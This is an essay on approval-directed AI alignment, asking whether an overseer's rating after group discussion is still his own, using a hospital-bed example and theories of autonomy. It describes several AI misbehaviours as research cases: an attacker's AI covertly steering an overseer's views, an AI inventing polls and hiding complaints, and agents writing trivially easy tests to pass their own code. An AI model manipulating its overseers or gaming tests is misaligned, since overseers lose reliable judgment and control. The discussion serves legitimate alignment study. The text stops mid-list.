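# Whether an overseer's verdict after group deliberation is still that overseer's own approval

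## What does it mean for an AI to follow one person's approval, and where do other people come in?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Most proposals give the system a goal, and researchers then ask whether it was the right one. A smaller group of proposals has the system take whatever action a particular person, the overseer, would approve of after careful thought. Researchers call such a system approval-directed. Its appeal is that nobody has to write down in advance what a good outcome looks like. But careful thought about a serious question usually involves talking to other people, who bring facts and arguments, their own values, and sometimes pressure. It is then unclear whether the final verdict is still the overseer's own.

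### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the idea in December 2014 in an essay that the wiki Arbital carries as *Approval directed agents*. Arthur is an AI and Hugh is its overseer. For each action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R(a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would eventually settle on for action a, Arthur picks

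a* = argmax over a of E[R(a)]

where the expectation E covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say.

Hugh does very little of this rating himself, because Arthur predicts what his ratings would be. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend longer on each decision than any real person could. He can also rate smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, instead of its final move. But Hugh's limits still apply, because Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, while an ideal chess program plays moves that are good. Christiano says Arthur's performance is limited by the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

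He argues that, in exchange for that ceiling, the design requires few decisions in advance and its failures are mild. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of in that situation, so nobody has to decide beforehand how to handle it. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything carelessly, Arthur would act half-heartedly rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values with all its ability. The essay supports these claims by reasoning about the design and reports no experiments.

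In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later experimented with a close relative of approval-directed agents. They trained agents one step at a time, rewarding each step with its immediate payoff plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step would help later on. The agents got no credit for later outcomes. In one experiment, an agent wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that almost any code would pass, and the approval-based training did not. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes rejects the algorithms that Christiano later proposed for building approval-directed agents but tries to rescue the intuition behind the original idea. Byrnes leaves open what happens when a learned stand-in for the overseer drifts away from the real one, and how any stand-in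 could judge plans that the overseer does not understand.

### What "at length" leaves open

The whole proposal depends on what Hugh would say under certain conditions, which Christiano describes in more than one way. In one version, Hugh understands the situation and has "a few hours" to answer. In another, he can draw on powerful computers, hindsight and "many assistants". In a third, he sits at his desk for a few hours under completely normal conditions. Christiano offers this last version because he worries that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, perhaps so much that Hugh cares less about the real world. Christiano thinks a few hours would keep Hugh close to his ordinary values and beliefs.

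That seems plausible if Hugh is working alone, but less obvious if he is in a meeting, where an hour may be enough. The same doubt applies to his assistants, since one who argues about what the papers imply could leave Hugh with quite different ratings from one who just fetches them.

A companion essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, explicitly allows for other people's input. Christiano imagines receiving a question Q and spending a few days on it with all the normal tools, including conversation, so he may "consult a friend". He also has an oracle, J, that instantly returns his own considered judgment on any other question he asks. R^J(Q) is the answer he reaches with J's help. J captures his considered judgment when J = R^J, meaning that another round of thinking with access to all of J's answers would leave every answer unchanged. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that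 at least one such J exists, provided J may give randomised answers.

The friend creates a difficulty that the equation does not touch. Christiano notes that the outcome also depends on him and on his environment, and he then holds both fixed. The friend is part of that environment. Swap in a friend with different values, and the same man facing the same question may end up with a different considered judgment. Both would satisfy J = R^J, and the definition gives no reason to call one of them more truly his. (Christiano later came to think of ideal deliberation as collective in any case.)

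One reason not to forbid conversation is that an overseer who consults nobody may know too little to oversee anything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a principle of informed oversight, under which the overseer should know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and should always endorse outputs correctly. An overseer facing a complicated plan would at least have to ask the AI about side effects. Co-deliberators, those who take part in the discussion before the overseer gives a verdict, can therefore include AI systems as well as people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) counts AI critics and debate among existing proposals for extending human judgment. Farquhar and colleagues would let the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, though they warn that this makes it easier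 for a single bad action to win a high rating. They also use "overseer" for any source of reward, including prediction markets and entire research projects. The question of whose verdict it is comes up when the AI acts because Hugh in particular said yes, but it hardly comes up on this broader usage, where there may be no single person whose approval is at stake.

### Deliberating with others and deliberating as a group

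People use "deliberation" for anything from a jury's work to a chat over dinner. In *What is Collective Deliberation?* (2025), the philosopher Vasiliki Xiromeriti limits it to shared reasoning that meets three conditions. First, the participants communicate and assess the possibilities together. Second, they do so on purpose, as part of something larger they intend to do together, and with background agreement about which kinds of consideration count. Third, reasonable people are likely to disagree about the question, and no independent check can settle it, unlike the question of when a train arrives, which somebody can look up.

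The second condition does much to distinguish deliberation from other kinds of group discussion. A committee on AIDS prevention might agree to weigh medical considerations and leave out religious ones, even though its members have religious views. Bargainers also want a joint result, but each works out privately what the others would accept, whereas deliberators have to offer reasons that count as reasons for the group. In a mere conversation, the participants' conclusions don't commit anyone to anything or feed into a decision. Xiromeriti places consultative deliberation between conversation and a binding decision. Her example is a hospital's clinical ethics committee, whose conclusions go to other bodies that make the rules. When an overseer talks to colleagues and then rates an action alone, the process is closest to consultative deliberation.

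Xiromeriti builds no standard of quality into this sense of deliberation, and she allows that participants may withhold information or misrepresent their reasons to get their way. They may also agree for different reasons, as when a company board votes unanimously for higher wages because one member expects higher productivity and another is a socialist. We therefore learn rather little about how Hugh came to approve from the fact that he did so "after deliberation".

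It also matters whether participants who reason together do so in their own names or in the group's. Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, calls those who reason in their own names a team of deliberators and those who reason in the group's name a deliberative team. He shows why groups that must act are pushed towards becoming deliberative teams. Suppose a three-member cabinet committee may not borrow or print money. A hawk wants to hold taxes, raise defence spending and cut other spending. A dove wants to hold taxes, cut defence and raise other spending. The third member, who dislikes contention, would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget balances. But if they decide each issue by majority vote, they will hold taxes and raise both kinds of spending, which does not balance and which no member supports. To fix this, the members have to work out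 what the committee should think instead of what each of them thinks, and the committee's position on at least one issue will then differ from the majority vote on that issue.

A group can thus reach a verdict that no member holds. Approval-direction calls for the verdict that Hugh himself gives after the discussion.

### The hospital beds

Suppose a hospital has more patients than beds, and its AI proposes a rule that gives scarce beds to the patients with the most expected years of life ahead. The AI will put the rule into effect if Hugh, its overseer, rates it 50 or more out of 100. Arthur, the AI in Christiano's proposal, would instead compare ratings across all the available actions. The cut-off is a simplification, equivalent to a choice between adopting the new rule and keeping the present one, where keeping the present one always scores just under 50. The AI can also ask Hugh directly,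 and Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes have Arthur do this even when Arthur could have predicted the answer.

Hugh first rates the rule 30 on his own. He then discusses it with three colleagues who had each rated it 80. Afterwards he rates it 56, a little more than halfway towards their rating, and the AI puts the rule into effect.

Pettit's distinction already matters here. If the four of them had voted before anyone spoke, the rule would have passed three to one, with an average rating of 67.5. Hugh's own rating would still have been 30, so an AI that answers to Hugh would have had no approval to act on. His 56 counts as his approval only if he gives it as his own verdict. If he was asking himself what all four could jointly support, he has entered a group verdict where his own should go, and the number would be the same either way.

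The numbers are also compatible with very different meetings. Here are four.

- In the data history, a colleague brings survival figures that Hugh had not seen. He had marked the rule down because he thought forecasts of life expectancy were too poor to ration beds by, and the figures show that they are much better than he believed.
- In the fairness history, Hugh learns no new facts. He had objected that the rule is unfair to the old. A colleague argues that an old patient has already had the years that a young patient stands to lose, and that the present first-come rule favours people who live near the hospital. Hugh turns this over and finds that he agrees.
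- In the senior history, a doctor whom Hugh has respected for twenty years says the rule is right. Hugh could not reconstruct her reasons, but he thinks she is usually right about such things, and he raises his rating.
- In the career history, a colleague remarks that the promotions panel meets next month and that several of its members are keen on the rule. Hugh thinks no better of the rule than he did that morning.

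A real meeting would probably contain some of each. Separating them shows how little the AI can tell from the rating, since in every case it receives a 30 followed by a 56. The career history also fits the word "deliberation" poorly. Doctors setting a bed policy have not agreed to count promotion as a consideration, and the remark works more like an opening offer in a negotiation than a reason. Pettit suggests protecting discussion from bargaining by taking it "offline", so that the group forms a judgment and somebody else decides. Hugh's meeting is not offline, because the rule takes effect if he raises his rating by twenty points, and that gives anyone who wants the rule a motive to get those points however they can.

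The meeting also creates a problem for one of the safeguards in approval-direction. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes follows the researcher Abram Demski in describing this safeguard as letting the current human evaluate the AI's plans. A plan to brainwash Hugh then scores badly because the current Hugh would hate it. But Hugh rates the bed rule 30 before lunch and 56 after lunch. Using the earlier Hugh as the standard would guard against the career history but would also discard the survival figures.

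### Own, binding, correct

Three questions about the 56 are easy to confuse. The question of ownership is whether the judgment is Hugh's own or someone else's that he is voicing. The question of authority is whether the fact that he gave it is a reason for the AI to comply, beyond any merits the rule has. The question of correctness is whether the rule is a good way to allocate beds. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others.

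In the chess example, Hugh's opinion of a move can be entirely his own and still be wrong, and Arthur, by design, plays the move anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the reverse case, in which an AI helping to plan a city settles on one layout for every neighbourhood. It believes that residents would agree "if they knew better", and gets the plan adopted by inventing polls and hiding complaints. Even if the layout is the best one, the AI lacks the residents' approval, and the paper presents the scenario as an example of misalignment.

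A rating is most clearly not the overseer's own when it came from someone else. Christiano worries that someone other than Hugh, the overseer, might enter ratings into the data from which Arthur, the AI, learns, and he distinguishes reported approval from real approval. The career history case falls somewhere between a forged rating and a sincere one, because Hugh entered the number himself and had reasons for it.

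Authority and ownership are the hardest pair to distinguish, since in an approval-directed system authority is supposed to come from ownership. If the hospital had moved Hugh to another post the day before the meeting, his 56 could still be sincere and well informed, but the AI would have no more reason to act on it than on a visitor's. Suppose instead that he tells the AI he would still say 30 himself, but that his colleagues feel strongly and it should treat his answer as a yes. Hugh has then decided to let his colleagues' judgment about the rule count, though he doesn't share it.

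## Could the overseer's solitary judgment serve as the standard instead?

The simplest way to keep other people's values out of Hugh's verdict is to define his considered judgment as whatever he would conclude alone. An AI could act on that solitary judgment and ignore the meeting, or it could act on his verdict after the discussion and use the solitary judgment as a baseline to measure how the meeting changed his view.

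Suppose Hugh's 30 was a quick first rating, and two hours alone with the proposal would have taken him to 38. Instead, he spends the two hours discussing it with his colleagues and then rates it 56. If B is the rating he would have reached alone and R is the one he gives after the discussion, the influence of the discussion is R − B, or 18 points. He would have raised his rating by the other eight points on his own.

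Somebody has to predict B, since Hugh can't both attend the meeting and miss it. Ordinary records of careful judgment are a poor guide to B because they often reflect discussion. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) lists discussion with collaborators among the ways people work through slow problems such as medical advice or a criminal trial. An AI that learned from such judgments would learn what Hugh concludes after talking with others.

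Acting directly on the baseline would also have drawbacks. In the data history, where a colleague brings survival figures that Hugh had not seen, the AI would keep the present bed rule because of a belief about forecasts that Hugh no longer holds. More time alone might not help him. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about studying in a room where time runs faster than outside, argues that people who never have to explain or defend their research pursue unproductive ideas and make small mistakes that ruin the work. It adds that a closed group would help, but that groups are prone to groupthink.

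### Christiano and Dai on telling talk from manipulation

In 2021 Christiano discussed the baseline as a measure of manipulation with Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Christiano had pictured a future in which automated systems read people's messages before they do and report each message's intended effect. Dai described an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI would also try to avoid raising suspicion. Dai asked how a filter could distinguish this from a normal conversation about morality.

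Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker's AI generates many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable AI on the receiving side can make the same prediction. But predicting that a message will change Paul's mind doesn't show whether the change is bad. Christiano granted that defining ideal deliberation as an individual activity would at least let him talk about how far a message pushes him away from it. But he said it is "probably more accurate" to think of it as a collective activity. On that view, other people's messages are part of the process, so there is no undisturbed deliberation to compare against.

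Dai doubted that an AI could compute the deviation even under the individual definition. The attack he had in mind imitates ordinary talk about what one ought to do. It needn't involve threats or any falsehood that someone could look up, and any error it introduces is philosophical, so neither Paul nor his AI can detect it.

Christiano supposed that the attacker samples a few things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that most favours the desired conclusion. Say that at each turn a colleague of Hugh's might naturally make any of five remarks, which would move Hugh's rating by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +4 points. A colleague who picks among them at random moves the rating by 0.2 points a turn on average, or about one point over six turns. An adviser who always picks the most favourable remark moves it by 24 points, from 30 to 54, and the rule passes, even though an honest colleague might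 have made any one of those six remarks.

Christiano thought a defending AI would notice after a few turns that the errors kept favouring the same side. But he also noted that the defender sees only the remark the attacker sent, not the ones it discarded, so it might be unable to tell a suspiciously favourable remark from an honest discussion that leads the same way. He expected this to happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the overseer and his AI don't, or when the overseer has separate reasons to defer to a process that includes those people. Those are the main reasons for holding a meeting, so this limit is less reassuring than it sounds.

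Dai also tried to design a filter, and his attempt shows the risk of treating every departure from a baseline as suspect. His imagined AI models what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flags anything at the edges of that range. But people change their minds in unexpected directions, by thinking or by talking to others who are uncompromised. Dai's own AI might then warn him that if he voices his new view, Christiano's AI will flag a possible attack and may block him. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted people would conclude. Christiano preferred to look at a message's effects instead of modelling the speaker, though he agreed that for this kind of attack his proposal would look a lot like Dai's. They did not settle the matter. Dai has since suggested in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, roughly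 the problem of knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy.

### Deliberating apart

If nobody can reliably tell good discussion from bad, people could at least do some of their thinking before they talk. Christiano (2021), in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, proposes something like this for a whole society. He uses "competition" to include making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, which includes learning from one another. He wants the results of deliberation not to depend on who is winning the competition. For example, two people, Alice and Bob, might let AI systems compete for them while they deliberate.

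Conversation doesn't fit on either side of this division. Christiano considers it a critical part of deliberation. People need it to reconcile conflicting wishes, others have knowledge and ways of thinking that we lack, and hearing a good argument from someone who takes a view seriously can be a step in evaluating that view. He adds that contact with others helps people stay sane. But once Alice and Bob are talking, each has a motive to filter what they say, play on the other's fears, and become smarter faster than they would otherwise choose to so that they can manipulate the other.

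One of Christiano's suggestions is that Alice and Bob split up and deliberate separately, potentially for a very long time, before they reconvene. They might still interact in the meantime, but they couldn't really learn from each other. Reconvening could also be hard, since either of them may have turned hostile while apart. Christiano mentions some exotic remedies, such as sharing details of their histories, and expects the process to be messy.

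Hugh deliberated separately in a small way when he rated the bed rule before the meeting. The rating recorded where he stood and perhaps made him harder to sway. But every difficulty that Dai raised still applied once the meeting started. Separate deliberation only postpones exposure to other people, unless the group never reconvenes.

Isolation may also remove a check on bad thinking. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* describes a community whose reasoning is so dysfunctional that it reaches insane conclusions. Normally such a community would lose out to others with more accurate views, but a complete decoupling would protect it. In the comments, Dai estimated that more than half of the future's potential value will be lost because people fail to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further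 10 per cent to harder ones. Neither based his estimate on data, and both included failures by groups as well as individuals, so the estimates don't show whether Hugh would do better alone.

In his other comment, which applies more directly to Hugh, Dai says that the wish to look intelligent or loyal drives much of what people think and say, and that he has no good picture of how people would reason without it. A solitary Hugh would have no promotions panel to please, but he also wouldn't risk embarrassing himself in front of colleagues with a bad argument.

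### A committee made of copies

HCH is an attempt to let Hugh consult imitations of himself instead of other people. The name is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano described it in 2016 as the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and he said it had plenty of problems.

Hugh receives a question and a machine that answers questions. The machine answers whatever he asks by perfectly imitating what he would say if he were given that question and the same machine. Asking it is therefore like asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask further copies. In Christiano's earlier essay on Arbital, the oracle J did the same job by returning Hugh's own considered judgment on any question, but there Hugh might also have consulted a friend, and here he can't.

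To rate the bed rule, the first Hugh might ask one copy how accurate forecasts of life expectancy are and another whether the rule is unfair to the old. The second copy might ask a third what old patients would lose under the rule, and a fourth who loses under the present one. In any finite version, the copies at the bottom answer unaided. Each copy above them combines the replies it gets and passes its answer up, until the first Hugh gives a rating. If each copy asks five questions and there are six levels below the first Hugh, 19,531 Hughs take part. Nobody can build the perfect imitator, so practical versions use an algorithm to predict what Hugh would say, and they are no more capable than that algorithm.

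Every participant in HCH is a copy of Hugh, so it keeps out other people's values and avoids conflicts between members who want different things. Dai has argued that this could matter a great deal, because economic theory attributes many of the inefficiencies of real organisations to such conflicts.

They also have no one to tell them what Hugh has missed. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists two advantages of groups: members identify one another's incorrect suggestions, and random errors tend to cancel when a group averages its estimates. Copies would lose much of both. If each of n advisers errs with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of their estimates errs with standard deviation

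σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the judgments of four people whose errors are unrelated cuts the error in half. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.8, an invented but not absurd figure for copies of the same man, then averaging 19,531 of them cuts it by only about 11 per cent. HCH mostly divides up work instead of averaging, but a copy that checks another copy's work is likely to overlook the same things. All the copies start with Hugh's low opinion of life-expectancy forecasts, and one of them would have to doubt it before any of them looked for the survival figures. The copies are more likely to find the fairness argument, since one among thousands might well notice that the present rule favours people who live near the hospital.

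Errors that the copies don't share can still build up. If a conclusion depends on 100 separate answers, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Extra copies could double-check the answers and catch many of these errors.

Double-checking helps less against a mistaken argument that Hugh finds persuasive. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and reports that the Hugh at the top urgently needs to hear about something else. If its argument is gripping, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next. In a very large tree, the copies above could attend to only some of these arguments, and those that reached the top would be the ones Hugh finds hardest to resist, whether or not they were sound. Hugh could end up manipulated this way even if every copy shares his values and is trying to help.

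The copies would also be working under strange conditions, each with a fragment of the problem and perhaps half an hour or a day to work on it. On a hard question, a copy might spend all its time catching up on what earlier copies had found and add nothing. And the AI was supposed to follow the Hugh who works at the hospital. It isn't obvious that a copy who exists for only one afternoon, and spends it on actuarial tables, would weigh patients' interests as that Hugh does.

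### Which solitary Hugh?

HCH is one way to extend a person's thinking without consulting other people. Hugh could also think at his desk for a few hours, or for a thousand years with a perfect memory, either with a library or in an empty room. These versions of Hugh might disagree, so whoever sets the baseline has to choose among them.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early and influential proposal of this kind, rejects solitude. It suggests that a powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if, among other things, we knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky says explicitly that the AI should not work out who you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". He argues that leaving out interaction would make the forecast less realistic, because people predictably interact, and would also leave out the social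 forces that make people nicer. He also allows the extrapolation to exclude some social influences as not worth including, such as trash-talk television, so the choice of what to include isn't purely factual. His reasons carry over only partly to an AI that answers to Hugh, because he was writing about an AI meant to serve all of humanity, including other people's values.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether anything could make one such procedure the right one. He is questioning the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value. The procedure is supposed to turn a jumble of human values into something coherent, and on this view there is no independent truth for the result to match. Somebody still has to distinguish procedures that idealise a person from those that brainwash them. Carlsmith considers three ways to do this.

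Suppose we pick the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information seems the most neutral option, but a being with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and the things it cared about might mean nothing to the person it came from. Its conclusions might also depend on the order in which it learned things. And information alone doesn't settle conflicts between values. The procedure needs further features to do that, such as calm or empathy, and choosing them is already a value judgment.

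A person may have no single view about how they want to reflect, so their actual attitudes may not settle which reflection procedure to use. It is also unclear why their preferences about reflection should overrule all their other preferences, or how anyone could criticise a bad choice of procedure if their actual attitudes decided it. Appealing to their idealised attitudes is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Requiring that the person endorse the procedure after going through it doesn't help, because effective brainwashing would also meet that requirement.

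One of Carlsmith's cases suggests that being alone does little to settle whether a judgment is the overseer's own. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it he might call the change brainwashing, and afterwards he would call it an insight. (Carlsmith looks at whether an influence is suspect when it would have worked whatever its content, but the novel may well work because of its content.) The altruist would be alone in the ordinary sense while he read. If the solitary Hugh may read, other people's values can reach him through books, and if he may not, he is in the position of a doctor deciding a medical question without the medical literature.

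Carlsmith concludes that we can treat hypothetical versions of ourselves as advisers, and that it is up to us which of them to trust. That counts against imposing a solitary baseline on Hugh. If he normally decides by talking to colleagues, an AI that acted on what he would have thought alone would replace his way of deciding with its designer's. Hugh could adopt the baseline himself, and he might have good reason to if he knows that he gives in to others in meetings.

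### What use the baseline keeps

A more sweeping objection is that no baseline is really solitary. Dai asked Carlsmith whether an idealised self should live in a world where people use morality to cooperate, attack rivals and gain status. Carlsmith answered that he usually starts by imagining "ghost" versions of himself who stand outside society and so have little need to signal or coordinate. But he added that the ghosts begin with his current values, which came from growing up in a society where people use morality in all these ways. His ghost starts out caring about status as much as he does, though he expects it to care less about his own affairs once it looks at the world as a whole. Dai saw no reason why his own idealised self should be like that.

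The objection is right that Hugh's values come from other people. Even alone at his desk, he thinks with concepts his teachers gave him, and he may give extra weight to the opinion of a senior doctor who isn't in the room. His solitary 38 was therefore already subject to other people's influence before the meeting. And if learning a value from others were enough to make it theirs instead of his, he would have had no values of his own before the meeting either.

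The objection defeats the claim that the solitary verdict should prevail because it is purer, but the baseline is still useful as a record of where Hugh started. B can help to show what changed during the meeting, even though earlier events influenced B. Similarly, a nurse who weighs a patient before and after a course of treatment learns how much the patient's weight changed, even though years of meals other people cooked affected the first weight.

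The record would be more useful if it included how much Hugh's solitary ratings ordinarily vary. He might reach different ratings alone on different mornings, or after reading the same papers in a different order. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability in what a person would want "spread." If Hugh's solitary ratings would average 38 with a standard deviation of 9, then his 56 is two standard deviations above the average, and the meeting probably influenced it. A rating of 43 would be well within the range he might have given alone.

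So a large gap is a reason to ask Hugh what happened in the meeting, but its size doesn't show why his number changed. The survival figures and the remark about the promotions panel could each have moved it by exactly 18 points. A gap of zero doesn't show why he gave his number either. Suppose Hugh would have reached 56 alone by slowly coming to accept the fairness argument, but in the actual meeting he never considered that argument and said 56 because of the panel. R − B would then be zero, even though he gave the number to protect his career.

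## What makes a judgment that others influenced a person's own?

The question of whether Hugh's 56 is his own is close to one philosophers have long studied as personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Most theories require both competency, which covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which concerns how a person relates to the desires and values they act on. Hugh is a competent doctor in all four histories, so theories that disagree about him disagree mainly over authenticity.

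These theories mostly concern desires, values and the actions they lead to. Hugh's 56 is a judgment about the rule, but entering it is also an action. In the data, fairness and senior histories, he enters 56 because he thinks the rule deserves it. In the career history, he enters 56 but still thinks the rule deserves 30. No theory of autonomy can make 56 his own judgment there, because he doesn't believe it. A theory can only show whether the choice to enter 56 was his own, and people can lie autonomously. An AI would therefore need to know whether Hugh means the number before any test of autonomy could help it.

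### Endorsing one's own motives

People can observe what is going on in their minds and approve or disapprove of it. Frankfurt (2005) thinks this ability is probably unique to humans, and decades earlier he had based an influential account of autonomy on it. Someone who wants to eat a cake has a first-order desire. They may also have a second-order volition, which is a desire that the first-order desire be the one that moves them to act. On Frankfurt's account, they eat the cake autonomously if they have this volition and identify wholeheartedly with their desire for cake. *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* (Lee, 2023) contrasts this with someone who fails the test because they want the cake but would rather not want it.

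Hugh passes in the data and fairness histories, assuming he wants good evidence and good arguments to move him. He probably passes in the senior history too, since he seems content to let his trust in the senior doctor move him. In the career history, the result depends on how he regards his wish for promotion. If he is ashamed of how much promotion matters to him, he fails, like an addict who hates the craving he gives in to. If he thinks any sensible doctor looks after his career, his choice to say 56 is autonomous.

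The word "identify" has two possible meanings here, and both cause some trouble. If it means only acknowledging that a desire is part of oneself, the ashamed Hugh identifies with his ambition, and an addict can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, much of anyone's character fails the test, since most of us have traits that are plainly ours but that we don't much like.

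A better-known objection is that endorsement leads to a regress. Hugh's desire to be the sort of person who trusts senior colleagues might have come from senior colleagues. If his first-order desires need backing from a second-order desire, that desire seems to need backing from a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that the philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary, and that Frankfurt conceded his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which is roughly having no inclination to change the state of one's motives. Peeters thinks Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

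The regress would also end if there were an attitude from which nobody could be alienated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) treats the desire to govern oneself as the only plausible candidate. But if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it also lies behind what they do when they fail to govern themselves, so it can't distinguish self-governed actions from other actions.

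I doubt the regress matters much in practice for Hugh's case, because few people would say he must approve of a judgment at five levels for it to be his. The trouble with satisfaction is that a skilled manipulator could produce it.

### Two Hughs with the same mind

Suppose there are two Hughs with exactly the same beliefs, values and abilities. Both give the rule a rating of 56 because they think it is fair to the old. One came to think so in the meeting, by thinking through a colleague's argument. A team of brainwashers installed the same conviction in the other against his will, along with everything he needs to endorse it. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs psychological twins. Most people want to say that only the first Hugh's view is his own, but a test based only on a person's present mental state has to treat the two alike.

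One reply is to accept this result. According to Weimer, Frankfurt appears to do so, though in discussing free action and responsibility rather than autonomy. This is slightly at odds with Frankfurt's earlier remark, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The brainwashed Hugh's will matches his second-order volitions, and the match is certainly not his own doing.

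Another reply is that the brainwashed Hugh must lack some ability that the other Hugh has, such as the ability to question the new conviction. Weimer answers that a manipulator could leave that ability intact and make the conviction so central to Hugh's identity that Hugh judges everything else by it and rarely thinks to question it.

Many philosophers have concluded that whether a judgment is a person's own depends partly on the person's history. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes theorists who look for the right structure in a person's mind, such as Frankfurt, from those who add conditions on how the person came to have that structure, such as Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele.

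Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, keeps the idea that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and "assimilates them to himself". He adds a requirement of procedural independence, meaning that nothing may influence the process of identification in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Lee gives the usual examples of such undue influences, including brainwashing, misinformation, blackmail and coercive threats.

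Whether Hugh passes Dworkin's test therefore depends on the details of the meeting. If the colleague in the data history left out the figures that counted against the rule, Hugh's change of mind rests on misinformation, and he fails the test even though nothing seems wrong to him. In the career history, if the colleague who mentioned the promotions panel sits on it and meant her remark as a threat that a low rating would harm Hugh's career, his choice was not procedurally independent. If she was only passing on news, it may well have been.

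It is hard to say what makes an influence alien without already knowing which influences leave a person autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy raises this problem for historical accounts in general. Vice argues that, even apart from this problem, some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still aren't autonomous. A defender of Dworkin can reply that a list of agreed examples is useful even without a general theory. That seems right for forged figures and open threats, but a list helps little with the senior doctor, whose influence comes from twenty years of being good at her job.

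### Would he mind, if he knew how it happened?

Christman, a philosopher of autonomy, gives the person more say in whether a desire is authentic. In his 1991 account, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. By 2009 he had changed the condition to non-alienation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a desire is authentic under this later condition if and only if the person would not be alienated from it if they reflected critically on the process that led to it. Being alienated from a desire means judging it negatively or reacting to it with a negative emotion. Lee adds that the reflection must be sustained over time and in a variety of contexts.

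We can picture this as showing Hugh a recording of the meeting. In the data history, he would see himself read the survival figures and change his mind, and he would have nothing to regret. He would probably have nothing to regret in the fairness history either. In the senior history, he might not mind what he saw, or he might be embarrassed by how quickly his rating rose once she spoke. Most doctors would be embarrassed by the career history, although a contented careerist might not be.

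The recording would be more useful against the adviser from Christiano's exchange with Dai, who always picks whichever natural remark best serves his purpose. Hugh might wholeheartedly endorse the view he reaches, and so pass Frankfurt's test. But if the recording also showed him all the remarks the adviser had discarded, he might no longer trust that view. Christman's condition covers this case because it depends on how Hugh would react to the real history, including the parts nobody told him about.

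Weimer objects that the reaction would still come from Hugh's present mind. Brainwashers who can install a conviction about bed allocation can presumably also install gratitude for the brainwashing, in which case Hugh would watch the recording with pleasure. Carlsmith had a similar worry about letting people approve a reflection procedure after they have been through it. Paul Benson, another philosopher of autonomy, makes a related point with an example that doesn't involve brainwashers. He describes a capable eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look and spends a lot of time and money on her appearance. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she might not have resisted them even if she had seen how she came to hold them.

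The usual reply is to add conditions on the reflection, for example that nothing distorts it. But then someone has to say what counts as distortion, which was the problem with Dworkin's list. Christman's test works best on people whose judgment was sound before the episode. That may be good enough for a single meeting, since an afternoon with three colleagues is unlikely to have changed Hugh's whole way of thinking, but it is less reassuring about an adviser who has had years to influence him.

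### Going around a person's reasoning

Mele tries to say what the brainwashers did wrong without relying on how their victim would feel about it. His test concerns values and preferences, which he calls pro-attitudes. As Weimer sets it out, a person does not authentically hold such an attitude if all of the following are true:

- They acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise their values.
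- As a result of the bypassing, they are practically unable to shed it.
- They did not arrange the bypassing themselves.
- They have never had other attitudes that would support identifying with it, apart from any that were themselves unsheddable products of such bypassing.

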